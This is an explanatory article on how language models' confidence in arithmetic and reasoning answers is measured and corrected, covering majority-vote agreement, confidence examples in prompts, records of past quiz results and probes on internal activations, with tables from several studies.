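To measure agreement, a program extracts only the final answer from each response and takes the most common one as the model's answer. Researchers call this self-consistency or majority voting, although the most common answer does not need more than half the votes. If n of the N responses gave that answer, the agreement confidence is c = n/N.

Suppose a model solves 68 × 74 fifty times, writing out its steps each time, with these invented results.

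| Final answer | Solutions |
|---|---|
| 5,032 (correct) | 30 |
| 5,022 | 5 |
| 4,932 | 4 |
| 5,132 | 3 |
| 5,042 | 3 |
| 4,832 | 2 |
| Three other answers | 1 each |

The program reports 5,032 with a confidence of 60%. The answer is correct, and another fifty solutions would almost certainly produce the same winner, because the next most common answer has only 5 votes. So 60% is a good estimate of how often a single solution is right, but it is far below the chance that the winning answer is right. If every problem in a test had this result, the winning answers would be 100% accurate at an average confidence of 60%, giving an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.40.

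If agreement is a calibrated measure of confidence, the most common answer should be wrong on two in five of the problems where 60% of solutions agree on it. It is wrong less often than this when slips scatter over many answers, which makes the model underconfident, and more often when most solutions share the same error, which makes the model overconfident.

The share c is also less precise with fewer samples. Its standard error is about √(c(1 − c)/N) for N samples, so a true share of 60% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points with 50 samples and 15 with 10. Very small samples also inflate confidence, since c is always 100% when there is only one solution.

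Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Boosts Calibration for Math Reasoning*, compared this share with two other ways of turning votes into a measure of confidence. One uses the number of different answers, which is nine in the example, and gives 1 − 9/50 = 82%. The other pairs the winner with each rival, takes the winner's fraction of the pair's votes, and multiplies the fractions together. The winner has 30 of 35 votes when paired with 5,022 and 30 of 34 when paired with 4,932, and the product of all eight fractions is 53%. On GSM8K word problems, the simple share had the lowest Brier score of the three for every model in the table below, though by a small margin.

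The researchers drew 16 step-by-step solutions per problem. The table compares the simple share with the token confidence of the final answer.

| Model, on GSM8K | ECE, answer tokens | ECE, agreement | Brier, answer tokens | Brier, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (base) | 0.505 | 0.148 | 0.488 | 0.185 |
| Mistral-7B (instruction-tuned) | 0.467 | 0.163 | 0.458 | 0.180 |
| Mixtral-8x7B (base) | 0.307 | 0.173 | 0.312 | 0.156 |
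| Mixtral-8x7B (instruction-tuned) | 0.236 | 0.085 | 0.238 | 0.086 |

For answer tokens, the two scores are nearly equal in every row. This happens when a model is close to 100% confident in every answer, because both scores then nearly equal its error rate. Agreement at least halved the Brier score. For the instruction-tuned Mixtral, drawing more than eight solutions per problem hardly improved the score.

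### More than 650 tests

The largest study of how reasoning affects agreement is Apple's *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025). Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations of base and instruction-tuned Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with about 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They drew 50 responses to each question at the normal temperature and scored the most common answer with a smoothed version of ECE that does not depend on fixed bins.

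Every prompt began with five solved problems, which also set the style of the response. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The example answer was "72" in the brief style, a full sentence containing 72 in the second style, and, in the third, a chain of thought that worked out 48/2 = 24 and 48 + 24 = 72. Because every prompt included worked examples, the study cannot show how the examples themselves affect confidence.

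The questions came from GSM8K, from OpenMathInstruct (mostly competition-level mathematics) and from two collections of factual questions. The researchers used chains only for mathematics. Some models, especially Qwen models, wrote out working even when prompted for a brief answer, so for mathematics problems the researchers discarded brief answers longer than about 15 characters.

| Model and style of response | GSM8K | Harder mathematics |
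|---|---|---|
| Base, brief answer or sentence | Well calibrated | Well calibrated |
| Base, chain of thought | Underconfident | Underconfident |
| Instruction-tuned, chain of thought | Underconfident | Overconfident |

Base models that answered at once, even those with fewer than a billion parameters, were well calibrated in nearly all the tests. On the harder mathematics, the calibration errors of the 4-, 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base models were between 0.017 and 0.031 without a chain of thought and between 0.20 and 0.23 with one. A base model that has to solve word problems in one word may get most of them wrong and still be well calibrated, because its fifty answers to each problem vary enough to give a low confidence.

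With a chain, base models on GSM8K behaved as in the 68 × 74 example. Nakkiran and colleagues report that the winning answer was almost always right but had a "weak plurality", so accuracy was close to 100% and confidence was well below it. This underconfidence leads users to do some unnecessary checking, but it is much safer than overconfidence, which gives them no reason to check.

Instruction-tuned models were often overconfident when they answered without a chain of reasoning. A comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B suggests that the tuning method matters. The base model and a version further trained to imitate good responses were both better calibrated than a third version, which was also trained on people's preferences between pairs of responses.

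### Why predicting text rewards calibration

It is surprising that base models are calibrated at all, since developers train them only to predict the next token. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this calibration to the training penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that followed.

Take a large group of questions on which a model gives its favourite answer a probability of 70%, counting all the ways of wording that answer together, and suppose that the favourite is right on only 60% of them. The part of the penalty that depends on this 70% averages

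$$-0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3 \approx 0.696$$

If the model lowered the favourite to 60% and raised the other answers in proportion, the average would be

$$-0.6\ln 0.6 - 0.4\ln 0.4 \approx 0.673$$

A simple rule, "when at 70%, go down to 60%", would thus reduce the penalty by 0.023 per question. The researchers prove that a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no rule of this kind would reduce its penalty. They also prove a version for imperfect models, which implies that a model with a calibration error of e could reduce its penalty by at least 2e². Here e is 0.1, so the guaranteed reduction is 0.02, close to the actual 0.023.

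To argue that training finds such rules, which these theorems do not show, the researchers assume that a base model has already learned every improvement that is easy for it to learn. The assumption is plausible because training removes easy mistakes first and earlier work proved a similar but weaker claim. It remains a conjecture for real language models.

Whether a rule is easy to learn depends on how soon the model can predict its own answer. A model chooses one token at a time, so it cannot lower the probability of a whole answer directly. To take the favourite from 70% to 60%, it must give every text that ends in that answer about 0.64 times its former weight relative to the rest. For each possible next token v, this means changing its probability p(v) to

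$$p'(v) \propto p(v)\,\bigl[1 - 0.36\,g(v)\bigr]$$

where g(v) is the chance that the response will end in the favourite answer if it continues with v.

If the model answers with a single token, g is 1 for the most likely token and 0 for every other, so the model only has to make that one token less likely. With a chain of thought, the first token might be "First" or "68", and neither shows what the final answer will be. To apply the rule, the model would have to predict at every step how often it will reach each answer before it has done the calculation, but it writes a chain because it cannot get the answer without one.

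Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if these forecasts are available inside the network, a small addition to it can carry out the rule. It is again a conjecture that training will produce this computation, and so is the reverse claim that calibration breaks down when the forecasts are hard to make.

The theory does not predict whether a model that reasons step by step will be overconfident or underconfident. On GSM8K, the model is underconfident when its confidence is measured by vote share, because its slips lead to many different wrong answers and the right answer wins with only a modest share of the votes. To become calibrated there, the model would have to make fewer slips in its working, so that it reached the right answer more often. A rule for adjusting confidence cannot achieve that unless the model can already tell which answer is right.

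The theory also does not cover models trained with rewards or preferences, since their training no longer minimises this penalty. It applies only to questions that resemble the training text, and the researchers expect it to fail on the misconceptions in TruthfulQA.

### A test with small adapters

To test whether foresight goes with calibration, Nakkiran and colleagues trained adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a network whose original weights stay fixed. For each GSM8K question, they collected the 50 final answers that a base model had given. They then trained an adapter to produce answers in the same proportions directly from the question, with no working. In the 68 × 74 example, it would have to write 5,032 with a probability of 60% and 5,022 with a probability of 10%. The adapter only has to imitate the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

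On 2,000 questions held back from training, they measured the gap between the model's answer frequencies π and the adapter's probabilities π̂:

$$\text{gap} = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\hat{\pi}(a)}$$

The gap is zero if the two match exactly. Five sizes of Qwen2.5 and three response styles gave 15 combinations. Where the gap was small, the base model was well calibrated. The large gaps and large calibration errors came from chain-of-thought responses, except in one case, where the smallest model answered in full sentences.

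The result fits the theory, but most of the pattern comes from comparing responses that have a chain with responses that don't, and these differ in many ways besides foresight. The small model that answered in sentences is more informative because it wrote no chain, yet its adapter still did badly and its calibration was poor, as the theory predicts. This support is limited because it comes from one case in a single family of models.

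### Overconfident or underconfident

The claim that reasoning makes models overconfident rests mostly on token confidence and stated confidence. A model that is overconfident by those measures can be underconfident by agreement on the same problem, as the fifty solutions to 68 × 74 show. Suppose each chain ends with 99% token confidence in its own answer. Since 60% of the chains are right, token confidence is 39 points too high for a single solution. The vote is right every time, so the 60% agreement is 40 points too low as a measure of confidence in the winning answer.

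Difficulty also matters, since the instruction-tuned models were underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on harder mathematics. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* adds evidence from hard questions. In its main experiment, 53 participants in a graduate course drew 265,000 samples, 50 for each question they tried. The questions included GPQA science questions, which have four options each, and problems from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers below 1,000.

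| Model, prompt and test | Average agreement | Winning answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, direct, GPQA | 80% | 52% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, chain of thought, GPQA | 79% | 58% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, direct, AIME | 58% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, chain of thought, AIME | 61% | 44% |

Agreement exceeded accuracy in every row, but asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced this overconfidence on both tests. On GPQA, expected calibration error fell from 0.30 to 0.22. Among answers with at least 80% agreement, the share that was wrong fell from 39% to 28%. The participants wrote their own prompts, so the wording varied, and the model may sometimes have reasoned without being told to.

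Multiple-choice questions can also raise agreement, because with four options a wrong answer can only be one of three letters, while a wrong product can be any of thousands of numbers. But the model was also overconfident on AIME, which has a thousand possible answers, so the number of options cannot be the whole explanation.

Müller, Popovič and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about agreement in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026). They collected 685,000 responses from 12 instruction-tuned and reasoning models, ten for each prompt. The tests included two sets of arithmetic word problems, GSM8K and SVAMP, which the models answered with chains of thought. Of the four measures they compared, only agreement was well calibrated. The models' stated confidence was mostly high whether their answers were right or wrong.

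They present this as extending the Apple result to long reasoning. That is hard to reconcile with the Apple study's own tests of reasoning chains on GSM8K, which showed poor calibration. Scoring may explain part of the difference. Müller and colleagues scored every response, not just the winning answer, and set each response's confidence to the share of responses that gave the same answer. In the 68 × 74 example, 30 correct responses get 60% confidence and 20 wrong ones get between 2% and 10%. ECE is then 0.27, compared with 0.40 for the winner alone, because the rare wrong answers have suitably low confidence.

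Their main comparison also uses the correlation between confidence and accuracy, which does not detect a constant gap between them. A model that is right 80%, 90% and 100% of the time at confidences of 60%, 70% and 80% has a perfect correlation, although it is always underconfident by 20 points. The researchers report that plots of confidence against accuracy also matched well, so scoring may not explain all of the disagreement. The studies agree that an answer to a word problem is usually more reliable when more of the repeated solutions reach it, which is the more useful point for a user.

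### When most solutions share the error

Voting removes errors only if they differ from one solution to the next. Suppose a model reaches the right answer to a problem in 40% of its solutions and one particular wrong answer in 50%. A single solution has a 40% chance of being right, but a vote becomes almost certain to choose the wrong answer as the number of solutions grows. If the wrong answer appeared in 95% of solutions, a program that used agreement as its measure of confidence would report that answer with 95% confidence.

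This is common on hard questions. Althoubi's *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting made one model less accurate than a single response on 57% of the GPQA questions, and another on 66%. In the experiment with 265,000 samples, GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement on 77% of its GPQA results, and 48% of those answers were wrong. Its answers were more consistent than those of the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, but no more accurate.

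*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) examines the extreme case, in which a model gives the same wrong answer every time. As Althoubi describes the experiment, the researchers drew fifteen responses to each question and tried to detect errors from how much the responses varied in meaning. The AUROC was 0.88 for errors that changed between responses but 0.46, slightly worse than chance, for errors that did not. This is expected because fifteen identical wrong answers vary no more than fifteen identical right ones. Larger models made fewer errors that changed between responses, but repeated errors stayed as frequent or became more so. Repeated errors may therefore make up a growing share of the remaining errors as models improve.

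Some agreement on wrong answers arises without any shared mistake, because when a model cannot solve a problem, one of its wrong answers will still get the most votes. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) separates this effect of voting from errors that a particular model tends to repeat. In its tests of open models on GPQA and AIME, the effect of voting explained essentially all the agreement on wrong answers.

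Bare arithmetic should be different, though none of these studies tested it. A product of two four-digit numbers has so many possible wrong answers that random slips would rarely lead many solutions to the same one. If many solutions agreed on a wrong product, that would therefore suggest a common cause, such as a systematic carry or alignment error. Low agreement should be a good warning of random slips.

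A model can be underconfident on average and still make confident errors. Suppose that the winning answer is right on 980 of 1,000 problems, with an average agreement of 85%. On each of the other 20, a shared error wins with 95% agreement. Average confidence is about 85% and accuracy is 98%, so the model is underconfident by about 13 points. But all 20 errors are above a 90% confidence threshold, so a user who rechecked only the answers below it would find none of them.

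Giving more weight to responses with higher confidence does not solve the problem. Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting the votes on eight models and five sets of problems, and none of the 280 combinations was reliably better than a plain vote. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right in only 56% of cases.

Comparing different models is more promising, because *Too Consistent to Detect* found that the errors one model repeats often differ from those of another. But in an exploratory check in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, two of three Claude models chose the same wrong answers as GPT models more often than chance would predict.

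## Worked examples that include a confidence level

Confidence examples are worked solutions that also show a model how sure to be of its answer. Using them to correct the model's stated confidence takes less computation than using agreement confidence, because they only make the prompt longer, while agreement confidence requires many solutions to every problem.

One example from CalibratedMath, the arithmetic test by Lin and colleagues, pairs the question 517 − 898 with the correct answer, −381, and the label "Confidence: 67%". The percentage is roughly how often GPT-3, the model in the experiment, got subtractions of this type right.

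### What correct solutions leave out

Worked-example prompts normally include only correct solutions, none of which expresses doubt. The same eight solutions could be given to a model that solves 60% of similar problems or to one that solves 95%, so they contain no information about how often the model will fail. If the examples alone determined stated confidence, both models would state the same figure, and it would be wrong by at least 17.5 percentage points for one of them.

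A prompt in which every answer is right may even raise a language model's confidence, because a model tends to continue the pattern of a text. This has not been tested directly. A direct test would compare a model's stated confidence on the same sums with and without correct solutions in the prompt. The closest experiments measured token confidence on other tasks.

*A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested LLaMA models with 7 to 30 billion parameters on text classification and question answering, but not on arithmetic. The models were given up to eight solved examples without confidence levels. The table shows two of the eight tests for the largest model. In SST-2, the model judged whether a text was positive or negative. In Commonsense QA, it wrote an explanation before choosing an answer.

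| Examples in the prompt | SST-2, accuracy | SST-2, ECE | Commonsense QA, accuracy | Commonsense QA, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.7% | 0.083 | 35.6% | 0.048 |
| 1 | 93.0% | 0.163 | 58.9% | 0.232 |
| 2 | 94.0% | 0.139 | 60.8% | 0.290 |
| 4 | 96.4% | 0.112 | 64.4% | 0.283 |
| 8 | 96.4% | 0.080 | 65.3% | 0.289 |

On SST-2, a single example nearly doubled the expected calibration error (ECE), and further examples brought it back down. Zhang and colleagues describe this as the general pattern, but their results are less regular. One example raised ECE in six of the eight tests and lowered it in the other two. Where ECE rose, it returned to its starting level only on SST-2.

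The low starting values are unimpressive because, without examples, the model's low confidence roughly matched its low accuracy. The direction of the error also differs between tests. With one example on SST-2, only 7% of answers were wrong, so overconfidence could account for at most 0.07 of the ECE of 0.163. More than half of the error was therefore underconfidence, which is fairly harmless. On the question-answering tests, the models were consistently overconfident.

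Zhang and colleagues also examined confident errors in a random sample of 100 questions. As they added examples, the share of wrong answers that had high confidence increased. This fits the argument that correct solutions don't teach a model to lower its confidence when it is likely to be wrong. However, the sample is small, and the examples also contained explanations, which can raise token confidence on their own.

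*Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) reports that accuracy generally improves with more examples, but calibration error changes erratically and sometimes increases.

### The CalibratedMath experiment

Lin and colleagues wanted GPT-3 to state how likely its own answers to arithmetic questions were to be right. They wrote programs that generate questions for 21 tasks in three groups:

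- **Add-subtract** has seven tasks, including sums, differences, rounding and number sequences.
- **Multiply-divide** has eight, including products, remainders, percentages and fractions.
- **Multi-answer** has six tasks with more than one correct answer, such as naming any prime number below 100.

The tasks divide further into types by the number of digits and how the numbers are written. Addition alone has 24 types, and the add-subtract group has 109.

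GPT-3 first answered every question without examples or steps. The researchers kept these answers fixed for the rest of the experiment and wanted only to attach better confidence levels to them. They therefore left the number of wrong answers unchanged and tried to reduce the share of them that carried high confidence.

Each confidence level was GPT-3's measured accuracy on 100 questions of one add-subtract type. If GPT-3 answered 67 of the 100 correctly, all 100 received the label 67%, including the 33 with wrong answers. GPT-3 was then trained on the questions, answers and labels. Training stopped after about 2,700 examples because more did not help.

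The main test used the other two groups, which contain operations missing from the training examples and differ in difficulty. GPT-3's median accuracy across question types was 21% for add-subtract but 65% for multi-answer, so a well-calibrated model had to be much more confident on multi-answer questions than on add-subtract ones. The table gives the Brier score and a calibration gap, which is like ECE but uses bins with equal numbers of answers. Lower is better for both.

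| Source of confidence | Multi-answer, Brier | Multi-answer, gap | Multiply-divide, Brier | Multiply-divide, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage stated by the trained model | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Token confidence in the answer, no training | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| Probability of "True" after the answer, trained | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
| Same confidence for every answer | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

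For the third row, the researchers trained GPT-3 to label its answers true or false and used the probability of "True" as its confidence. The last row uses the same confidence for every answer, set to the number that gave the best Brier score on the training questions.

Lin and colleagues conclude that stated confidence carries over reasonably well to new tasks, and the multi-answer results support this. The earlier formulas for a constant confidence imply that the last row used about 26% and that GPT-3 got about 58% of the multi-answer questions right. Always stating 58% would have given a Brier score of 0.244, the best score any constant could get. The trained model scored 0.220 without having seen any such questions, so its percentages helped separate right answers from wrong ones.

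The results are weaker for multiply-divide questions, the group closest to the products and quotients people ask models to compute. GPT-3 got only about 18% of these questions right, and its stated percentages had a slightly worse Brier score and a much larger gap than the constant. Ordinary token confidence did better without any training.

The form of the answer also mattered. In a second version, the model chose among five labels instead of writing a percentage. Its Brier score was worse than with percentages on multi-answer questions (0.290) but better on multiply-divide questions (0.127), where it also beat the constant. The labels were first names such as "john" and "sam", which worked very slightly better than a scale from "lowest" to "highest". GPT-3 evidently learned which label went with which kind of question, with little help from the everyday meaning of the words.

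A language model could take a shortcut by stating low confidence whenever the numbers are long. To test this, the researchers fitted a simple statistical model that used only the number of digits, the operation and the number format. It did clearly worse than the five labels on multiply-divide questions, with a Brier score of 0.177. On multi-answer questions, its Brier score was almost as good as that of the labels, at 0.297 against 0.290.

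### When the new questions are easier or harder

The trained model was underconfident on multi-answer questions because it had learned from harder questions. The confidence levels in its training data were mostly low, and it seems to have stated only percentages that appeared there.

A second experiment made the mismatch larger. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 on multiply-divide questions, where its accuracy rarely exceeded 50%, and tested it on the other two groups. The calibration gap was 0.099 on add-subtract questions, which are fairly similar in difficulty. On multi-answer questions it was 0.407, slightly worse than the 0.395 from giving the same confidence every time.

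Confidence examples therefore teach the model both a general level of confidence and a way to tell easy questions from hard ones. The general level is correct only if the new questions are about as hard for the model as the examples. In CalibratedMath the new questions were mostly easier, so the model stated too little confidence. Examples of two-digit sums should make the model overconfident on four-digit products, though this is an inference from the experiment.

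### One label for each type of question

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that using the same label for every question of a type is crude. Most two-digit multiplications are hard for GPT-3, so even 10 × 10 = 100 could receive a low confidence label. *ConfTuner* (2025), which trains models to state confidence, criticises such labels because they don't reflect differences in difficulty between questions of the same type.

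In arithmetic these differences can be large. For example, small models get 147 + 255 wrong more often than 147 + 293 because the middle digits of the first sum add up to 9. A confidence label based on the number of digits would be the same for both.

Such labels can be calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones on the same kind of question. Suppose a model answers 100 easy sums with 95% accuracy and 100 hard products with 20% accuracy, and states 95% confidence for every sum and 20% for every product. Its ECE is zero, and its AUROC across all 200 questions is 0.88. Within the sums, however, its AUROC is only 0.5 because the five wrong answers have the same stated confidence as the correct ones, so the labels don't help a user who asks only for sums to find the mistakes.

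### From one confidence example to fifty

Lin and colleagues also tried confidence examples in the prompt, without any training. For each new question they drew between 1 and 50 examples at random from the add-subtract set. They print one prompt with five:

| Question in the prompt | GPT-3's answer | Confidence shown |
|---|---|---|
| 57368 rounded to the nearest 100 | 57,400 | 19% |
| 7 less than 58 | 51 | 44% |
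| 877 + 47 | 924 | 59% |
| 517 − 898 | −381 | 67% |
| 247 less than 4895 | 2352 (wrong) | 0% |

The prompt then gives the question 5 × 145 with GPT-3's answer, 725, and leaves the confidence blank.

These five examples are misleading by themselves. Four of the answers are correct, but the average confidence is only 38%, because each percentage describes a whole type of question rather than the answer beside it. A model needs many examples to detect how confidence relates to correctness.

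With few examples, calibration was poor on both multi-answer and multiply-divide questions. It began to improve at 25 examples, and with 50 it was close to that of the trained model. Those 50 examples cover fewer than half of the 109 add-subtract types and include no multiplication or division. Lin and colleagues therefore suggest that GPT-3 already had some internal information about which answers were likely to be right, and that the examples showed it what to report.

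However, the researchers did not simply read the percentage that GPT-3 would have written. They took the five most likely tokens and averaged their values, weighted by probability. Suppose the model gives "90" a probability of 0.4, "50" a probability of 0.3 and "20" a probability of 0.3. The weighted average is

$$0.4 \times 90\% + 0.3 \times 50\% + 0.3 \times 20\% = 57\%$$

A user would see 90%, the single most likely value. Lin and colleagues did use the most likely value for the trained model in this comparison, so part of the improvement with 50 examples may depend on averaging, which most chatbot users cannot do. They report that the two readings differed more when there were few examples.

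It was also important to draw new examples for each question, because with a fixed set GPT-3 tended to copy the confidence level of the last example. In the prompt above, that would give 0% to the correct answer, 725. People who write their own confidence examples usually paste the same ones into every prompt, which is what caused this problem.

GPT-3 is an old base model, and newer models may need fewer examples. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, tested three examples on Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B with reasoning off, and gpt-oss-20b. Before each model answered a question, they asked it how likely it was to answer correctly. They then calculated the mean squared difference between this estimate and the share of 100 attempts that the model got right.

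| Mean squared difference | GSM8K, no examples | GSM8K, three examples | TriviaQA, no examples | TriviaQA, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.0444 | 0.0423 | 0.2717 | 0.2802 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0455 | 0.0429 | 0.2459 | 0.2724 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.0247 | 0.0237 | 0.1204 | 0.1217 |

On GSM8K word problems, the examples reduced the error by 4% to 6%. On trivia, they made all three models slightly worse, even though the examples came from the same collection as the questions. So three examples do very little for newer models too, at least when the model states its confidence in advance.

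### Showing a model its own record

CalibratedMath's examples show the confidence that GPT-3 should have had. Another approach is to show a model the confidence it actually stated and whether its answers were right. Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *REHEARSE*, do this with a 50-round quiz. The questions come from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and have four options each. In each round the model picks an option and states a confidence c, then receives a score:

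$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 30\log_2(4c) & \text{if the answer is right} \\[4pt] 30\log_2\dfrac{4(1-c)}{3} & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

A model that guesses at random and states 25% scores zero either way. Under this rule the best policy is to state the true probability of being right. For a model with a 60% chance of being right, three possible statements have these results:

| Stated confidence | Score if right | Score if wrong | Average score |
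|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +38 | −27 | +12 |
| 90% | +55 | −87 | −2 |
| 99% | +60 | −187 | −39 |

After the quiz, a program adds the record to the prompt for every new question. The record lists the chosen letter, the stated confidence, the correct letter and the score for each round, with running averages and a verdict such as "You are currently overconfident." It leaves out the quiz questions, so it shows only how the model's confidence compared with its results. The record is followed by an instruction to adjust confidence and think step by step.

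Fang and colleagues tested four models on GSM8K, TriviaQA (trivia questions) and MMLU-Pro (exam questions), using five random samples of 500 questions from each. On GSM8K, the full method cut Llama-3.1-8B's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.833 to 0.106 and raised its accuracy from 13% to 82%.

Almost all of this came from the steps. With step-by-step prompting and no quiz record, Llama's ECE was already down to 0.133 and its accuracy was 85%. With the record and no steps, its ECE was still 0.770. The effect of the record is clearer when the model writes steps in both conditions:

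| GSM8K, steps only → steps and record | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85.1% → 82.2% | 0.133 → 0.106 | 0.139 → 0.143 | 0.57 → 0.66 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 95.4% → 94.8% | 0.035 → 0.014 | 0.044 → 0.049 | 0.61 → 0.63 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 94.8% → 94.3% | 0.033 → 0.013 | 0.049 → 0.052 | 0.69 → 0.61 |
| o3-mini | 96.2% → 96.4% | 0.025 → 0.011 | 0.036 → 0.034 | 0.64 → 0.63 |

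The record lowered ECE for every model, but the Brier score got slightly worse for three of the four, and AUROC rose for two and fell for two. The models' average confidence became more accurate, but they did not consistently get better at identifying their mistakes.

On the other tests too, adding the record to step-by-step prompting lowered ECE in all 12 combinations of model and test, although misconceptions have little in common with trivia or school mathematics. Overconfidence therefore seems to be partly a general tendency that a model can correct on one subject when given its results on another. But AUROC fell in 8 of the 12 combinations, from an average of 0.69 to 0.68.

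A general correction can also worsen calibration on a particular test. Without steps, gpt-oss-20B was already well calibrated on GSM8K, with an ECE of 0.011, but the quiz record raised this to 0.049. The record came from TruthfulQA, which is designed to provoke confident mistakes, so it may make the model more cautious than easy arithmetic requires.

### Which part of the record matters

The number of rounds had no consistent effect. On GSM8K, Llama's ECE was 0.077 with a record of 10 rounds and 0.106 with 50, while Gemma's was 0.055 with 10 and 0.014 with 50. Fang and colleagues take this as evidence that even a few rounds reveal a model's general tendency.

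They also replaced the scoring rule with one that adds c − 0.25 for a right answer and subtracts the same amount for a wrong one. They state that this rule also rewards honest confidence, but it does not. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, its average score is 0.2 × (c − 0.25), which rises with c, so the best policy is to state the highest confidence allowed.

On two models and two tests, the average difference in ECE between the rules was only 0.011, within the normal variation between runs. If the models had responded to the incentives in the scores, the second rule should have made them more overconfident. They probably responded instead to the simpler parts of the record that were the same under both rules, such as the list of right and wrong answers and the verdict on their confidence.

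Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, gave models a record without any such verdict. They offered each model nine programming jobs in a row, and the model gained $1 if it succeeded at a job and lost $1 if it failed. They chose the jobs so that the model had a 50% chance of being able to do each one. Before each job, the model estimated its chance of success and decided whether to accept. Earlier jobs and their outcomes stayed in the prompt, and they repeated the sequence 512 times.

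Every model still predicted more than 50% success on the ninth job. GPT-4.1's estimates hardly changed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered its estimates somewhat and was accepting only about half of the offers by the fifth job, which raised its profits. But its AUROC did not improve, meaning it got no better at predicting which jobs it would fail.

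## Signs of error inside the model, and training it to report them

A record of past results can lower a model's confidence in general, but it rarely helps the model tell which of its answers are wrong. The network may contain no sign of a mistake, or it may contain a sign that does not affect the confidence the model writes. In the second case, training can teach the model to report that sign. In the first, finding the mistake requires an outside check.

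Researchers look for signs of error inside a model with a **probe**, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. These are the numbers that each layer of the network produces as it processes a token and passes to the next layer. Researchers run the model on many questions, save the activations from one layer and label each set "right" or "wrong" using the answer key. The probe learns to predict the label from the activations, and the model itself stays unchanged. Lin and colleagues also fitted a linear probe to GPT-3 in their CalibratedMath study.

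On trivia, confident errors are largely a failure to report signs of error that are present inside the model. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* tested Gemma 3 4B on 1,000 questions. The model got 57% right but stated near-maximum confidence in 98% of its answers. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55, hardly better than chance. On the same questions, probes reached 0.81 on the last layer and 0.84 on a middle layer.

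### Probes on three-digit sums

In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) looked for signs of error in bare addition. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small instruction-tuned model, pairs of three-digit numbers to add, with totals below 1,000. They recorded the activations at the equals sign, just before the model writes the first digit of its answer.

The model got 3,329 of 319,972 sums wrong, or about 1%. All but one of the wrong answers had the wrong hundreds digit, so a probe that checks this digit covers nearly every error. To get enough mistakes to study, the researchers put together 800 sums, about half of which the model had got wrong. They trained probes separately for each of the model's 26 layers, using 70% of these sums for training and the rest for testing.

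Some probes were used to predict the hundreds digit that the model was about to write, and others to predict the correct one. A linear probe failed at both tasks, apparently because the network arranges the digits in a circle, like the hours on a clock, rather than along a line. A circular probe, which projects the activations onto a plane and reads the digit from the angle, did about as well as a small neural network. In the last few layers, the best probes predicted the model's own digit with about 92% accuracy and the correct digit with more than 90%.

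The probe's accuracy of above 90% on the correct digit is surprising. The model got about half the sums wrong, so a probe that only copied its choice would have been right about half the time. To score above 90%, the probe must have found the correct digit in at least 80% of the sums that the model got wrong.

Sun and colleagues then built error detectors. One kind flags an error when the two predictions differ. Another is a single classifier that directly predicts "right" or "wrong". Most detectors were more than 90% accurate, and the best reached 95%. The results were similar without solved sums in the prompt, with subtraction mixed in, with numbers of up to five digits, and with a second model, Phi-3.

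A probe might also succeed by doing the addition itself. To test this, the researchers trained probes on layer 5, where they could read most digits of the two numbers with at least 95% accuracy but could not yet predict the sum. So the network must do much of the addition before a probe can find the result. Sun and colleagues conclude that later layers hold partial, noisy information about the correct answer, which the probe refines but the model sometimes fails to turn into the right digit.

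Errors are rare in ordinary use, so a detector with 95% accuracy can flag more right answers than wrong ones. Suppose it catches 95% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 5% of right ones. In 100,000 sums with an error rate of 1.04%, it would flag 988 of the 1,040 wrong answers and 4,948 right ones. Only about one flagged answer in six would be wrong, but rechecking the flagged answers, about 6% of the total, would still find nearly all the mistakes.

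### What a successful probe does not show

A probe shows that information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it. Researchers choose the layer and train the probe with an answer key, but the later steps of the model's calculation need not use the pattern the probe finds. To show that they do, researchers would have to change the pattern inside the network and see whether the answer or the stated confidence changes. Sun and colleagues did not do this, nor did they ask the model how confident it was.

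A model's activations may even encode information about errors separately from the confidence it states. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites a finding by Miao and Ungar (2026) that the two lie along directions at right angles. Such a model could state 95% confidence whether or not its activations indicated an error.

A detector may also recognise difficult sums instead of wrong answers. Suppose a model makes errors only on sums whose tens digits add up to 9, where small models often fail, and that such sums make up 10% of those it gets right. A detector that flagged every such sum would catch all the errors and wrongly flag 10% of the right answers. On a test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, it would be 95% accurate without detecting any sign that a particular answer was wrong.

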